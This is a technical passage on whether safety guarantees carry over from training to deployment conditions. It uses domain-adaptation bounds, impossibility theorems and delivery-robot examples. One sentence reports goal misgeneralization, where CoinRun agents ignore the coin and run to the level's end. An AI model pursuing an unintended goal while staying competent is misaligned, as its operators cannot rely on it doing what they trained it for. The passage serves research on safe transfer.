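The proxy distance can underestimate the divergence, because it measures only the difference that one particular classifier detects, and a stronger classifier could detect a larger one. Even for linear classifiers, finding the best one is computationally intractable in general, and the best single linear rule may still detect less than the best pair of rules. Ben-David and colleagues warn that their approximation does not give a valid upper bound on the target error. An operator who puts a weak classifier's distance into the formula can get a reassuringly low number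 because the classifier missed differences between the environments.

Their experiment shows that the proxy is useful but loose. They trained a part-of-speech tagger on financial news and tested it on biomedical abstracts. With the original word features, the proxy distance was 1.796, which means the domain classifier was wrong only about 5% of the time. Half of that distance is about 90 percentage points, but the tagger's target error was 25%. Compressing the features randomly reduced the distance to 0.223 but raised the tagging error to 56%, because it destroyed information the tagger needed. A compression method that preserved how words relate to features common to both domains reached a similar distance, 0.211, with an error of 22%. A small distance therefore doesn't help if the source error has risen, and even when both are small, a large λ can make the bound uninformative.

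### A rare-event example

Suppose the delivery robot violates safety on 0.1% of steps in the first building, and its owners accept the same rate in the second. They train a domain classifier on inputs from both buildings, and it reaches an error of 48%, only slightly better than guessing. Most people would conclude that the buildings look almost identical. The proxy distance is 2 × (1 − 0.96) = 0.08, half of which is 4%, so the bound is

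0.1% + 4% + λ = 4.1% + λ

This is 41 times the budget before λ is counted, and a stronger domain classifier could only make it worse.

The bound can be exact. Suppose that 4% of steps in the new building approach a glass partition at speed, that no step in the old building did, and that the prior misses all of them. A domain classifier that recognises only glass identifies 4% of target inputs and no source inputs, so its error is 48%. If some rule in H classifies every step in both buildings correctly, λ is 0. The robot's true violation rate is then 4.1%, which equals the bound.

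A new carpet that appears in 4% of the target inputs would give the same 48% without changing the violation rate. The divergence counts every difference that the rules in H can express, whether or not it affects safety. Four extra percentage points hardly matter if an average error of 10% is acceptable, but they alone exceed a budget of 0.1%.

For the divergence term to be at most 0.1%, the domain classifier's error must be at least 49.95%. Distinguishing that from 50% by two standard errors takes about four million inputs. A safety team could conceivably collect that many from a fleet of robots, but the result would show only that one classifier failed to detect a difference.

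### Importance weights and the limits of support

A second kind of bound multiplies the source error instead of adding to it, which suits rare events much better. It assumes covariate shift, so only the frequencies of inputs change. Let r(x) be the ratio of an input's frequency in the target to its frequency in the source. Reweighting each source error by this ratio, known as its importance weight, gives the target error exactly:

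ε_T(h) = E_S[ r(x) · error of h on x ]

If no input is more than w times as frequent in the target as in the source, it follows that

ε_T(h) ≤ w · ε_S(h)

With w = 3, a violation rate of 0.1% can rise to at most 0.3%. The same argument applies to any kind of error, including misses alone.

In the earlier example of wide and narrow corridors, the share of dangerous moves that occur in narrow corridors rose from 10% to 60%, so the weight is 6 for narrow corridors and about 0.44 for wide ones. Reweighting the source misses gives the true target rate of 6.4%, and multiplying the overall source rate of 1.9% by the larger weight, 6, gives a limit of 11.4%. By comparison, the additive bound would be at least 51.9% + λ if H contains two rules that disagree only in narrow corridors.

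The method is fragile because the ratios usually have to be estimated from data. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, train a network to estimate them and separate the resulting error into a bias from wrong ratios, which more source data cannot remove, and random variation, which becomes severe when a few examples have very large weights. In the corridor example, 1,000 weighted source examples are equivalent to only about 265 unweighted ones. The variation is worse when violations are rare. If ten violations in 10,000 steps all have a weight of 1, the estimated rate is 0.1%, but if one of them has a weight of 50, the estimate rises to 0.59%.

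The assumption of covariate shift matters just as much. When Enabe and Provasi tested their certificate on real tabular data, its coverage on each split varied with the size of the shift in labels, and it failed once. The theory predicts this, but an operator without target labels cannot confirm from inputs alone that the labels have stayed the same.

The bound also gives no limit when the target contains inputs that the source cannot produce. If the first building had no glass, the ratio for glass is infinite, and no finite w exists. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) splits the target into two parts. It uses the weighted source error for inputs that the source can produce and assumes the worst case for the rest, which adds at most the probability of encountering them. For the robot, with w = 3 for familiar inputs and 4% of target steps facing glass,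 the limit is 4.3%, so the bound again has a large additive term.

More source data cannot remove that term. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) considers systems that may decline some inputs but must act on at least a fraction β of them, and that want to certify an error of at most α on the inputs they accept. It proves that no valid procedure can reliably issue such a certificate if the share of the target outside the source's support exceeds

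1 − (1 − α) · β

A robot that must act on every input (β = 1) with an error limit of 0.1% cannot get a certificate if more than 0.1% of target inputs are unsupported. If it may hand over 10% of inputs to a person, the threshold rises to about 10.1%. The 4% of steps where the robot faces glass then no longer rule out a certificate, provided it can recognise them and hand them over. The threshold does not depend on the amount of data collected.

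### Where the bounds can be tightened

For the error rates used here, the discrepancy distance of Mansour and colleagues is exactly ½ d_HΔH. It also works for other losses, so a collision could count for more than a scrape. Their bound also differs in that it compares h with the best rule in H for the source, not directly with the correct labels. Suppose the rule in use is the best in both buildings and has an error of 1% in each. If the divergence is zero, the bound of Ben-David and colleagues gives 3% (1% from the source plus 2% from λ), whereas the discrepancy bound gives 1%. Redko and colleagues add that one can estimate the discrepancy by measuring the flexibility of H on the available data, which usually gives a smaller sampling correction than the VC dimension.

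The disparity discrepancy, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, reduces the divergence itself. The proof above needs only disagreements between h* and the rule in use, so there is no reason to search over pairs in which neither rule is the one in use. The disparity discrepancy fixes h and looks for the rival h′ whose disagreement with it rises most from source to target:

max over h′ in H of [ P_T(h′ ≠ h) − P_S(h′ ≠ h) ]

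Suppose every rule in H marks a move as unsafe if it starts within some distance of a wall, and the new building has more moves that start three to five metres away and correspondingly fewer that start one to three metres away. Rules with limits of three and five metres disagree more often in the new building, which raises d_HΔH. If the robot's own rule, h, has a limit of one metre, no rival rule disagrees with it more often in the new building than in the old one, so the disparity discrepancy is zero. The improvement over d_HΔH is much smaller for flexible neural networks, because for almost any set of inputs they can represent a rival that disagrees with h on that set and matches it everywhere else. The bound also still contains λ.

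PAC-Bayes bounds average over pairs of rules instead of taking the worst pair. They apply to a randomised classifier that draws a rule from a distribution ρ each time it makes a decision. Germain and colleagues measure how much the average disagreement between two such rules changes from source to target. This change is at most ½ d_HΔH and is easy to compute. Their bound replaces λ with the change in the probability that two rules drawn from ρ are both wrong. This term is zero when source and target are identical, whereas λ may not be. A majority vote over the rules can have up to twice the error of the randomised classifier.

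Averaging has a serious drawback for safety. If every rule drawn from ρ treats the glass as open corridor, the rules agree in front of it, and the measured disagreement does not change. The extra violations are counted only in the joint mistakes, which nobody can estimate without target labels. The bound remains valid, but the part an operator can compute may look excellent despite these violations.

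### Numbers for deep networks

Researchers rarely calculated these bounds until recently. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 of them and found that none of the original papers had computed the whole bound. Given covariate shift and full support, only three had no term that required target labels. They adapted two of these and tested them alongside the third, which is a PAC-Bayes bound, and one other existing PAC-Bayes bound. The tests used images of digits and chest X-rays, in tasks chosen to satisfy both assumptions. All four bounds were vacuous, meaning that they allowed an error above 100%.

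Most of the looseness came from the sampling terms. In PAC-Bayes, the cost of learning from a limited sample depends on how far ρ has moved from a reference distribution π, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(ρ‖π). One simple version of the bound for m source examples is

source error ≤ 2 · observed error + 2 · (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / m

A trained network usually ends up far from a random starting point. With a KL of 5,000, m = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 20%. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore trained the network for one epoch on part of the data and centred π on the result. After further training, they centred ρ on the final weights and evaluated the bound on the data not used to choose π. Some of the bounds were then tight, and importance weighting gave the tightest one that needed no target labels.

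For rare events, the same formula bounds the source violation rate at about 0.29% if the KL falls to 20 and the observed rate is 0.1%. Allowing for covariate shift with w = 3 raises the bound to about 0.9%. This would be a good certificate for an image classifier, but it is nine times the robot's budget, even with every assumption favourable.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, extend the idea of a rival classifier by training the rival to agree with the original on source data and disagree with it on unlabelled target data. They use the result to bound the target error, and the bounds are consistently below 100% for deep networks. The bounds are "almost" provable because they assume that, from source to target data, the true labels' disagreement with the classifier increases no more than the trained rival's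 does. Rosenfeld and Garg report that this assumption held practically every time in their benchmarks. That is good evidence for the bounds on average accuracy, but much weaker evidence about a hazard that affects one step in a thousand, because such a hazard would barely change a benchmark score.

Newer work improves individual terms. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a computable bound for a trained network without modifying it. The bound applies only to new data from the same distribution, so it helps only with the source term. With the paper's recommended settings, the bound's excess over the training error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of examples. Ignoring constants, the excess is about 3% with a million examples, and reducing it to 0.1% would take a trillion.

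Another option is to calibrate a limit on violations using the conditions that a robot is likely to meet. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) does this for policies that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, and lets the robot abstain when its options look unsafe. With a limit of 5%, the median violation rate stayed between 2.7% and 4.4% in four test scenarios. In the fifth, where a parameter σ was 0.25, outside the intended range, the rate was 8.7%. The robot also abstained less there than under the original conditions, acting in 84% of cases instead of 78%. Task success fell from 70% to 59%, but it also fell to 61% in a scenario where the limit held. An operator watching abstentions and task success would have had little chance of telling these two scenarios apart.

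Other papers address λ. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) argues that earlier bounds are loose and impossible to estimate because they do not properly define a change in labels when source and target have different supports. It proposes a bound in which both covariate and concept shift can be estimated. Chen and Xia also allow the correct label to be random, which suits a robot whose move from a given position only sometimes ends in a collision. But estimating a change in labels still requires some labelled target data. If violations occur on 0.1% of steps, a sample of 100 labelled steps has about a 90% chance of containing none.

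## Why unlabelled data cannot guarantee transfer

Estimating λ requires target labels, which are much harder to collect than unlabelled target inputs. A robot can collect thousands of unlabelled inputs just by driving through a building. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, in general, no learner can use such inputs in place of labels.

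They study a learner that receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data. If the divergence and λ are both small, the bound guarantees a low target error. Ben-David and colleagues ask whether covariate shift can replace either condition. They prove two theorems:

- Covariate shift and a small divergence do not suffice.
- Covariate shift and a small λ do not suffice.

In both cases, the small quantity can be arbitrarily close to zero. For every learner and any amount of data, some labelling of the target still satisfies both assumptions and, with probability at least 50%, gives the learner a target error of at least 50%.

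### Twelve points on a line

A small example shows why a small divergence is not enough. Suppose a prior sees only the distance to the nearest obstacle, and H contains threshold rules, each of which marks a move as unsafe if the distance is below some limit. Twelve distances, in increasing order, alternate between target (T) and source (S):

T S T S T S T S T S T S

The six source distances are equally likely and all safe. The six target distances are equally likely and all unsafe, perhaps because the second building has slippery floors. The rule "everything is safe" makes no errors on the source but is wrong at every target distance.

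Two threshold rules disagree only on the interval between their limits. Because the points alternate, an interval contains at most one more point of one kind than of the other, so its source and target probabilities differ by at most 1/6. This is the divergence term, ½ d_HΔH. To find λ, take a limit just above the third target distance. It misses three of the six target points and wrongly flags two of the six source points, so its errors add up to 5/6, and no other limit does better. For "everything is safe", the bound is therefore

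0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1

The true target error is also 1, so the bound is tight. With 100 points of each kind, the visible gap shrinks to 1% and λ grows to 99%. (The paper states the two quantities loosely, as ξ and 1 − ξ for neighbouring points ξ apart. With n points of each kind, the exact values are 1/n and 1 − 1/n.)

Covariate shift holds here because no distance occurs in both buildings, so no input has two different labels. Ben-David and colleagues argue that this lack of overlap is the realistic case. When there are far more possible inputs than sampled ones, the same input hardly ever appears in both samples, and any labelling of the target is then consistent with covariate shift. For example, a robot's camera almost never records exactly the same image twice.

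The proof adds a second possible target with the same six distances, all of them safe. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it must produce the same rule. That rule is right about each target point in exactly one case, so its two target errors add up to 100% and at least one is 50% or more. Extra data of the same kind cannot help, because it would also be the same in both cases.

If the target distances are safe, λ is 0, because "everything is safe" is right everywhere. If they are unsafe, λ is 5/6. The data are identical in the two cases, so no method can estimate λ from them, however many unlabelled inputs it uses. Monitoring has the same problem, because the error of a prior already in use cannot be estimated from these data either. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can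 be determined only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible labelling of the target, so no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

A robot could avoid missing any unsafe move by treating every move as unsafe, but then it would never deliver anything. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study this trade-off for classifiers that may return several plausible labels. They require the returned set to contain the correct label in, say, 95% of safe cases and 95% of unsafe cases. Always returning both labels meets this requirement without any target data. But they construct pairs of target distributions that look identical without labels and need different thresholds. Any method that meets the requirement for both without labels must return unnecessarily large sets for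 one of them. A robot using such a method would stop more often than it needs to in that case.

### Reweighting the source data

A learner can also use importance weights in training, so that source examples resembling the target inputs count for more. Ben-David and colleagues give a pair of examples in which this weighting greatly reduces error on one target and greatly increases it on another whose inputs look the same.

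In a robot version, the source data consist of steps spread evenly along a 100-metre corridor. Every position is safe except the stretch from 85 to 95 metres. Each available rule has the form "safe up to some point, unsafe beyond it". The best rule for the source sets the limit at 85 metres and wrongly marks only the last five metres as unsafe, for an error of 5%. The rule "everything is safe" has an error of 10%. In the target, the robot works only in the last five metres.

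If those five metres are still safe, the 85-metre rule is wrong at every step and the robot does not move. Reweighting fixes this by putting nearly all the weight on source steps from the last five metres. Those steps were safe, so the learner switches to predicting that everything is safe and makes no errors.

Now suppose that the last five metres have become unsafe. The cautious 85-metre rule happens to be right at every step, but the learner receives the same data as before, so the same reweighting makes it switch to a rule that misses every hazard. The robot would then move more readily, which would probably look like an improvement.

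In this simple version, the second case is a concept shift, because the same positions change from safe to unsafe. Ben-David and colleagues remove the concept shift by alternating source and target positions within the last five metres, so that the two share no positions. Covariate shift then holds in both cases. λ is 10% in the first case and 5% in the second, and shortening the stretches can make λ arbitrarily small. The divergence term is 95%, since the last five metres contain 5% of source steps and all target steps. No learner can tell the two cases apart, which proves that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough to guarantee transfer.

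The importance-weighting formula still holds, but it requires covariate shift and a source that can produce every target input. Neither version of the second case meets both requirements.

### Matching learned features

Another approach is to train a neural network so that the source error stays low and a domain classifier cannot use the network's internal features to tell source from target. This reduces two of the three terms in the bound. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that it can also increase the third term, λ, and with it the target error.

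In their example, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and we can call those above −1/2 unsafe. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 are unsafe. The rule "unsafe between −1/2 and 3/2" is right about both, so λ is 0. If the network adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the divergence is zero. But the upper half is unsafe for the source, and the lower half is unsafe for the target. Any rule that uses these features is therefore wrong about each value in exactly one of the two settings, so λ is now 1, and a rule with no source errors is wrong about every target input.

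Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, prove that restricting the rules to those that use a particular set of features can never increase the divergence or reduce λ. They also give an example, adapted here to a robot, in which the training objective does not favour the right features. Suppose that in the first building every dangerous move happens close to an obstacle in dim light, and every safe move happens far from obstacles in bright light. In the second building, dangerous moves are still the close ones, but they happen in bright light and the safe ones in dim light. If half of all moves are dangerous in each building, light and distance each have the same distribution in both buildings. A network that keeps only distance therefore reaches zero divergence and zero source error, and so does one that keeps only light.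 The target error is 0% for the distance network and 100% for the light network.

Some evidence suggests that λ also rises in practice. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an earlier measurement in which λ was much higher for features trained to fool a domain classifier than for features from an ordinary pre-trained network.

Matching is especially risky when the rate of unsafe cases differs between source and target. If the features have the same distribution in both, any prior that uses them must flag the same share of inputs in both. Suppose 1% of inputs are unsafe in the source and 5% in the target. A prior with no source errors flags exactly 1% of inputs in each, so it misses at least four out of five unsafe inputs in the target. Monitoring the share of flagged inputs does not reveal the failure, because matching keeps that share constant.

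Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound, which also covers imperfect matching:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ · (d_labels − d_features)²

Here d_labels and d_features are the Jensen–Shannon distances between source and target labels and between source and target features. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound applies when d_labels is at least as large as d_features. For unsafe rates of 1% and 5% and perfectly matched features, the bound gives a total error of at least 0.5%, whereas the simple count above gives 4%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest possible.

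They also trained networks to transfer between three collections of digit images in which the digits occur at different rates. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly in the first few iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. A team with only source labels would have seen no reason to stop training.

### Overlap does not remove the difficulty

The constructions behind the two theorems use target inputs that the source never produces. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that learning can remain infeasible even when the source covers the whole target. They assume covariate shift, and also that the learner knows a very small class of rules, one of which is perfect on the target. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the exact result for a case in which no input is more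 than twice as frequent in the target as in the source. If there are N possible inputs, no learner can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ unless the source and target samples together number at least

√( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N )

This applies whenever ε + δ is below ½. The square root arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem. Suppose half of the N possible inputs are unsafe, in no recognisable pattern, and the source produces every input equally often. The target produces either only the safe half or only the unsafe half. The learner knows this setup and only has to find out which half the target produces. An unlabelled target input doesn't help unless the same input also appears in the labelled source sample, which becomes likely only once the samples number about √N. For black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, N is 2²⁵⁶. With ε and δ both at 10%, the learner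 needs more than 10³⁸ samples.

This result limits what a learner can find out from scratch, but a prior that already has a low source error will also have a low target error. The importance-weighting bound limits its target error to twice its source error, however large N is. In the hard example, no learner can reach a low source error without seeing a large share of all possible inputs.

Unlabelled data can still help, depending on the setting. Ben-David and Urner describe cases in which most of the very large sample can be unlabelled target inputs, and the learner needs no more source labels than in ordinary learning. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (2018), by contrast, analyses a setting in which additional unlabelled data do not improve the rate at which the error falls.

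### How often the worst case occurs

All these results concern worst cases, and many models do better in practice. Johansson and colleagues discuss a standard test in which a network learns from plain images of digits and then has to read digits laid over colour photographs. None of the target images could come from the source, yet earlier studies reached over 55% accuracy with source data alone, over 80% with unlabelled target images added, and over 95% with target labels. Unlabelled data helped, but accuracy remained well below the level reached with target labels.

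Source and target accuracy also tend to rise together across models, which suggests that natural shifts have some structure. But Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) find in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse this relationship, so models with higher source accuracy do worse on the target.

Some researchers have tried to describe this structure mathematically. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, argue that divergences can be far too pessimistic. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and target inputs from 0 to 1, and the correct rule in both is a threshold at ½. The divergence is substantial, but half of the source inputs fall in the target's range, so source data are about half as useful as target data. Hanneke and Kpotufe instead measure transfer by an exponent ρ such that,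 for every rule,

(target excess error)^ρ ≤ C · (source excess error)

Excess error is the error beyond that of the best rule in H, and C is a constant. If C = 1 and ρ = 1, a rule with a source excess of 0.01% has a target excess of at most 0.01%. With ρ = 2, the limit rises to 1%, so even an exponent that looks small can allow more error than a safety requirement permits. The main analysis also assumes that the best rule for the source is among the best for the target. This is plausible for many natural shifts, but unlabelled data cannot confirm it.

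Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, make a similar assumption about features. They suppose that at least one set of features the learner considers preserves the information needed on the source, places target inputs close to source inputs, and gives nearby inputs the same correct label. The learner can find such a set from source data alone if every wrong set lowers source accuracy, or by adding unlabelled target data if the wrong sets that remain leave some target inputs far from all source inputs. In the example with light and distance, neither check rules out light, so the learner needs target labels, but only a few because it is choosing between two candidates.

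Another response is to average over the situations a learner is likely to meet. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, assume that the learner is given the probability of each combination of source, target and correct labels. The best learner then gives each input its most probable label, and the remaining uncertainty about the target labels sets a minimum on any learner's average error. If the two versions of the twelve-point example are equally likely, this minimum is 50%. If the unsafe version has a 1% probability, the best learner predicts "safe" and has an average error of 1%, made up of a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of missing every hazard. Dong and colleagues deliberately give less weight to rare, hard cases, which is reasonable for average accuracy but much less reasonable for safety.

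### Assumptions and labels that restore a guarantee

*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) lists covariate shift and label shift as the two most common assumptions in this field. Under label shift, the proportions of safe and unsafe cases change, but each kind looks the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) shows how to recover the new proportions from unlabelled data. Suppose a prior flags 90% of unsafe cases and 5% of safe ones in the source. If it flags 22% of target inputs, the share q of unsafe cases satisfies

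0.9q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.22

so q is 20%, and the prior misses unsafe cases on 2% of steps. The calculation fails if the new building has hazards that look different. If the prior treats glass as open corridor, the glass adds almost no alarms, and the estimate stays reassuringly low.

Other assumptions allow the target to contain kinds of input that the source lacks. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) considers a source in which one combination of label and background never occurs, such as unsafe moves in dim light. It proves an upper bound on the target error, provided that inputs with a given label and background have the same distribution in source and target.

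One can also assume that the correct label rarely changes between similar inputs. This rules out the twelve-point example with unsafe targets, where the label changes at every step along the line. Ben-David describes a guarantee for a method that gives each target input the label of its nearest source example. The guarantee requires this assumption, covariate shift and sufficient overlap. One of its terms shrinks as source examples are added, but slowly when inputs have many dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving that term takes about 2,000 times as many source examples. The assumption is also doubtful for some hazards, since an image of clean glass can look almost the same as one of an open corridor.

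A small number of target labels can replace some of these assumptions. Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, study linear models in which the label influences the features, as a disease influences a medical scan. If the shift affects only a few directions in the data, a learner can take most of the model from source and unlabelled data and use target labels only to correct those directions. The number of target labels needed grows with the number of shifted directions instead of the number of features. Ignoring constants, with 1,000 features and three shifted directions, 30 target labels can replace 10,000. If the type of shift is unknown, their method fine-tunes several candidate models and chooses between them using a small labelled target sample.

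Ha and Chen note that if the inputs determine the label, rather than the reverse, unlabelled target inputs give no information about whether that relationship has changed. This applies to a safety critic, because a violation results from the state and the action. A list of the states and actions in the new building does not show that the floor has become slippery, although a record of how far the robot slid might.

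Han and colleagues' method needs no assumption about how source and target are related. It uses independent labelled examples of each class from the target to set that class's threshold. For K classes, a coverage of 1 − α in each class and an overall confidence of 1 − δ, the smallest number of examples per class that allows a finite threshold is

log(δ / 2K) / log(1 − α), rounded up

For two classes, 95% coverage and 95% confidence, the method needs at least 86 examples of each class. With fewer, it has to include that class in every answer, which for the unsafe class means flagging every input. At 99.9% coverage, the minimum rises to 4,380. If 0.1% of steps are unsafe, someone would have to label about 86,000 randomly chosen steps to find 86 unsafe ones, and about 4.4 million to find 4,380.

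## Why safe behaviour transfers worse than task skill

The bounds so far treat each step as a separate decision, but a robot takes thousands of steps in a row, and each affects those that follow. A mismatch between two buildings that is too small to notice in a single step can have a large effect over a whole episode. This can harm task skill as well as safety. Slutzky and colleagues expect safety to suffer more because, when the task changes, safe behaviour may have to change more sharply than behaviour that ignores safety.

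### How small mismatches build up

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose the robot follows the same policy in both buildings, and for every state and action the distributions of the next state differ by at most ε in total variation. The probability of a violation within T steps is then higher in the second building by at most

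1 − (1 − ε)^T

This follows from a coupling argument. Suppose one copy of the robot runs in each building, both start in the same state, and their random outcomes are linked so that they agree as often as possible. While the copies are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. They therefore stay in the same state for all T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. For a violation to happen only in the second building, the copies must have separated, which has probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T.

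For ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound is about 63 percentage points. Keeping it below 0.1 points over the same 1,000 steps would require an ε of about one in a million.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, criticise a common proof that adds ε at every step. After 2,000 steps, that method allows a change of 200 percentage points, though the maximum possible is 100. They instead track the overlap, the probability that the two distributions share, and show that at least a fraction 1 − ε of it survives each step. (Their ε is twice the one used here.) This limits the change to about 86 points after 2,000 steps.

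No smaller bound holds in general. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves a more general version of the bound and gives an example that reaches it exactly. In the equivalent robot example, the first building has no hazards, and every step in the second carries a 0.1% chance of a crash. The robot's records look the same in both buildings until the crash, so an operator watching them would have no warning.

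Discounting can hide the build-up from a safety critic. If every step has the same crash probability h, a perfectly accurate critic with Srinivasan and colleagues' default discount of 0.7 gives a score of

0.7h / (0.3 + 0.7h)

When h = 0.001, the score is about 0.002, far below the default threshold of 0.1, even though the robot has a 63% chance of crashing within 1,000 steps. The score reaches the threshold only when h is close to 0.05.

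The coupling bound can also be very pessimistic because total variation, like the divergence, counts harmless differences. Suppose the robot's stopping point follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A floor that shifts the average by just 0.025 mm gives an ε of about 0.001, but a robot that checks and corrects its position would hardly ever crash because of such a shift. Bian and Abate give an example where the bound is less pessimistic. They simplify a weather model with ε = 0.001 and calculate the chance of two rainy days in a row within three days. The bound allows an error of 0.3 percentage points, and the actual error was 0.04 percentage points.

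Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, make a similar worst-case assumption about changes to a robot's policy. They estimate how much probability an update moves to new actions, assume that all of those actions are unsafe, and limit the motors' torque to keep expected damage within a budget even in that case. When a real robot swirled a cup of almonds, the method reduced the average number spilled from 18.2 to 7.8. The calculation assumes that the robot visits the same states after the update as before, so it ignores how the effects of changed actions build up over time. To keep this error small, Held and colleagues raise the torque limit by at most 5% at a time and measure the rate of unsafe steps again after each update.

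### A guarantee for cascade systems

Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, prove a transfer guarantee for systems in which one part drives another without being affected by it. In a quadcopter, for example, the tilt affects how the position changes, but the position does not affect the tilt. They train a policy in a simplified simulator where it sets the tilt directly. In the full system, a separate controller makes the quadcopter follow the commanded tilt, with some error. If the policy meets its training constraint, it stays safe through step T with probability at least 1 − δ in the simplified simulator. In the full system, the probability is at least

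1 − δ − L · (e₀ + βD) / (1 − α)

Here e₀ is the expected tracking error at the start, meaning the gap between the actual and the commanded tilt. The guarantee has six assumptions:

- The tilt changes independently of the position and velocity.
- The simplified simulator predicts the motion exactly whenever the actual tilt equals the commanded one.
- At each step, the expected tracking error is at most α times its previous value plus β times the expected change in the command, with α below 1.
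- The expected changes in the command add up to at most D over the episode.
- The starting positions and velocities have the same distribution in both systems.
- A change of one unit in the tilt changes the distribution of the next position and velocity by at most L in total variation.

The last assumption converts the tracking error at each step into a mismatch ε, and the proof adds up these mismatches. Suppose L is 0.01 per degree, e₀ is 1 degree, α and β are both 0.5, and D is 10 degrees. The guaranteed probability of staying safe then falls by 12 percentage points. T does not appear in the formula, but D accumulates over the whole episode. If the quadcopter flies ten times as long and keeps changing its command at the same rate, D rises to 100 degrees and the loss to 102 points, so the formula no longer guarantees any safety.

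Rabiei and colleagues tested each controller setting from 100 starting conditions in simulation. Violations occurred only with slow, weakly damped controllers, which also had the largest tracking errors. This supports the general idea but is not a good test of the theorem, because the simulated equations of motion contain no random noise. Any error in the tilt therefore always changes the next velocity. The total variation distance is then 1 however small the error, so no finite L satisfies the last assumption.

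### Why safe control may depend more sharply on the task

The coupling bound applies to any event, so it limits the loss of task success in the same way as the rise in violations. In practice, though, a robot can often recover from a task mistake, such as a wrong turn on the way to a desk, but it cannot undo a collision. An agent can also keep its skill under shift without pursuing the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that CoinRun agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level generally ignored it when it was elsewhere and ran competently to the end.

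Slutzky and colleagues ask whether safety fails to carry over to new tasks because of current training methods or something inherent in safety. They compare how sharply correct behaviour changes with the task, using the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of a change in a function's output to the change in input that produced it.

Suppose a robot has to reach a desk 10 metres away. If the desk moves 10 cm sideways, a robot that drives straight at it changes its heading by about 0.6 degrees. A safe robot has to go round a glass partition in the way, and the same 10 cm may make the right-hand route shorter than the left-hand one. Its heading then jumps from, say, 20 degrees left to 20 degrees right. A neural network that has learned both routes may interpolate between them for a desk in the middle and drive into the glass.

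Their theorem covers a much simpler case, in which the state x changes according to

x_next = Ax + Bu + Gw

where u is the action and w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The reward at each step is −xᵀQx − uᵀRu, which penalises both deviations from the desired state and effort. The matrix Q defines the task by determining which deviations matter most, and R is fixed. The best action is a matrix K times the state. A teacher that ignores safety uses K_unsafe(Q), which gives the highest expected reward under random disturbances that average zero. A safe teacher uses K_safe(Q), which gives the highest reward under the worst disturbances of limited total energy. Control engineers call this H∞ robustness.

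Theorem 1 compares the Lipschitz constants of these two functions of Q:

Lip(K_safe) ≥ κ³ / (‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖² · ‖R⁻¹‖)) · Lip(K_unsafe)

‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. The alignment factor κ is at most 1, and it is high when one direction of the state is close to being the slowest to settle, the easiest to steer and the one where control is penalised least. The theorem requires ‖A‖ to be below a limit that depends on B and R but never exceeds about 0.41, so disturbances must die out quickly. It also requires A, B and G to be symmetric and all four fixed matrices to commute, which lets the proof split the system into one-dimensional problems. A third, milder condition excludes some cases in which A or G has no effect in the aligned direction.

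In one dimension, the matrices become numbers a, b, q and r, and both constants are easy to calculate. For small q, the safe controller has size bq / (r(1 − |a|)), so its slope is b / (r(1 − |a|)). The standard solution for the unsafe controller has its steepest slope at q = 0, where it is |a|b / (r(1 − a²)). Dividing the first slope by the second gives

(1 + |a|) / |a|

This is 3 for a = 0.5 and always above 2. The safe controller reacts more strongly because random disturbances partly cancel, while the worst ones reinforce each other.

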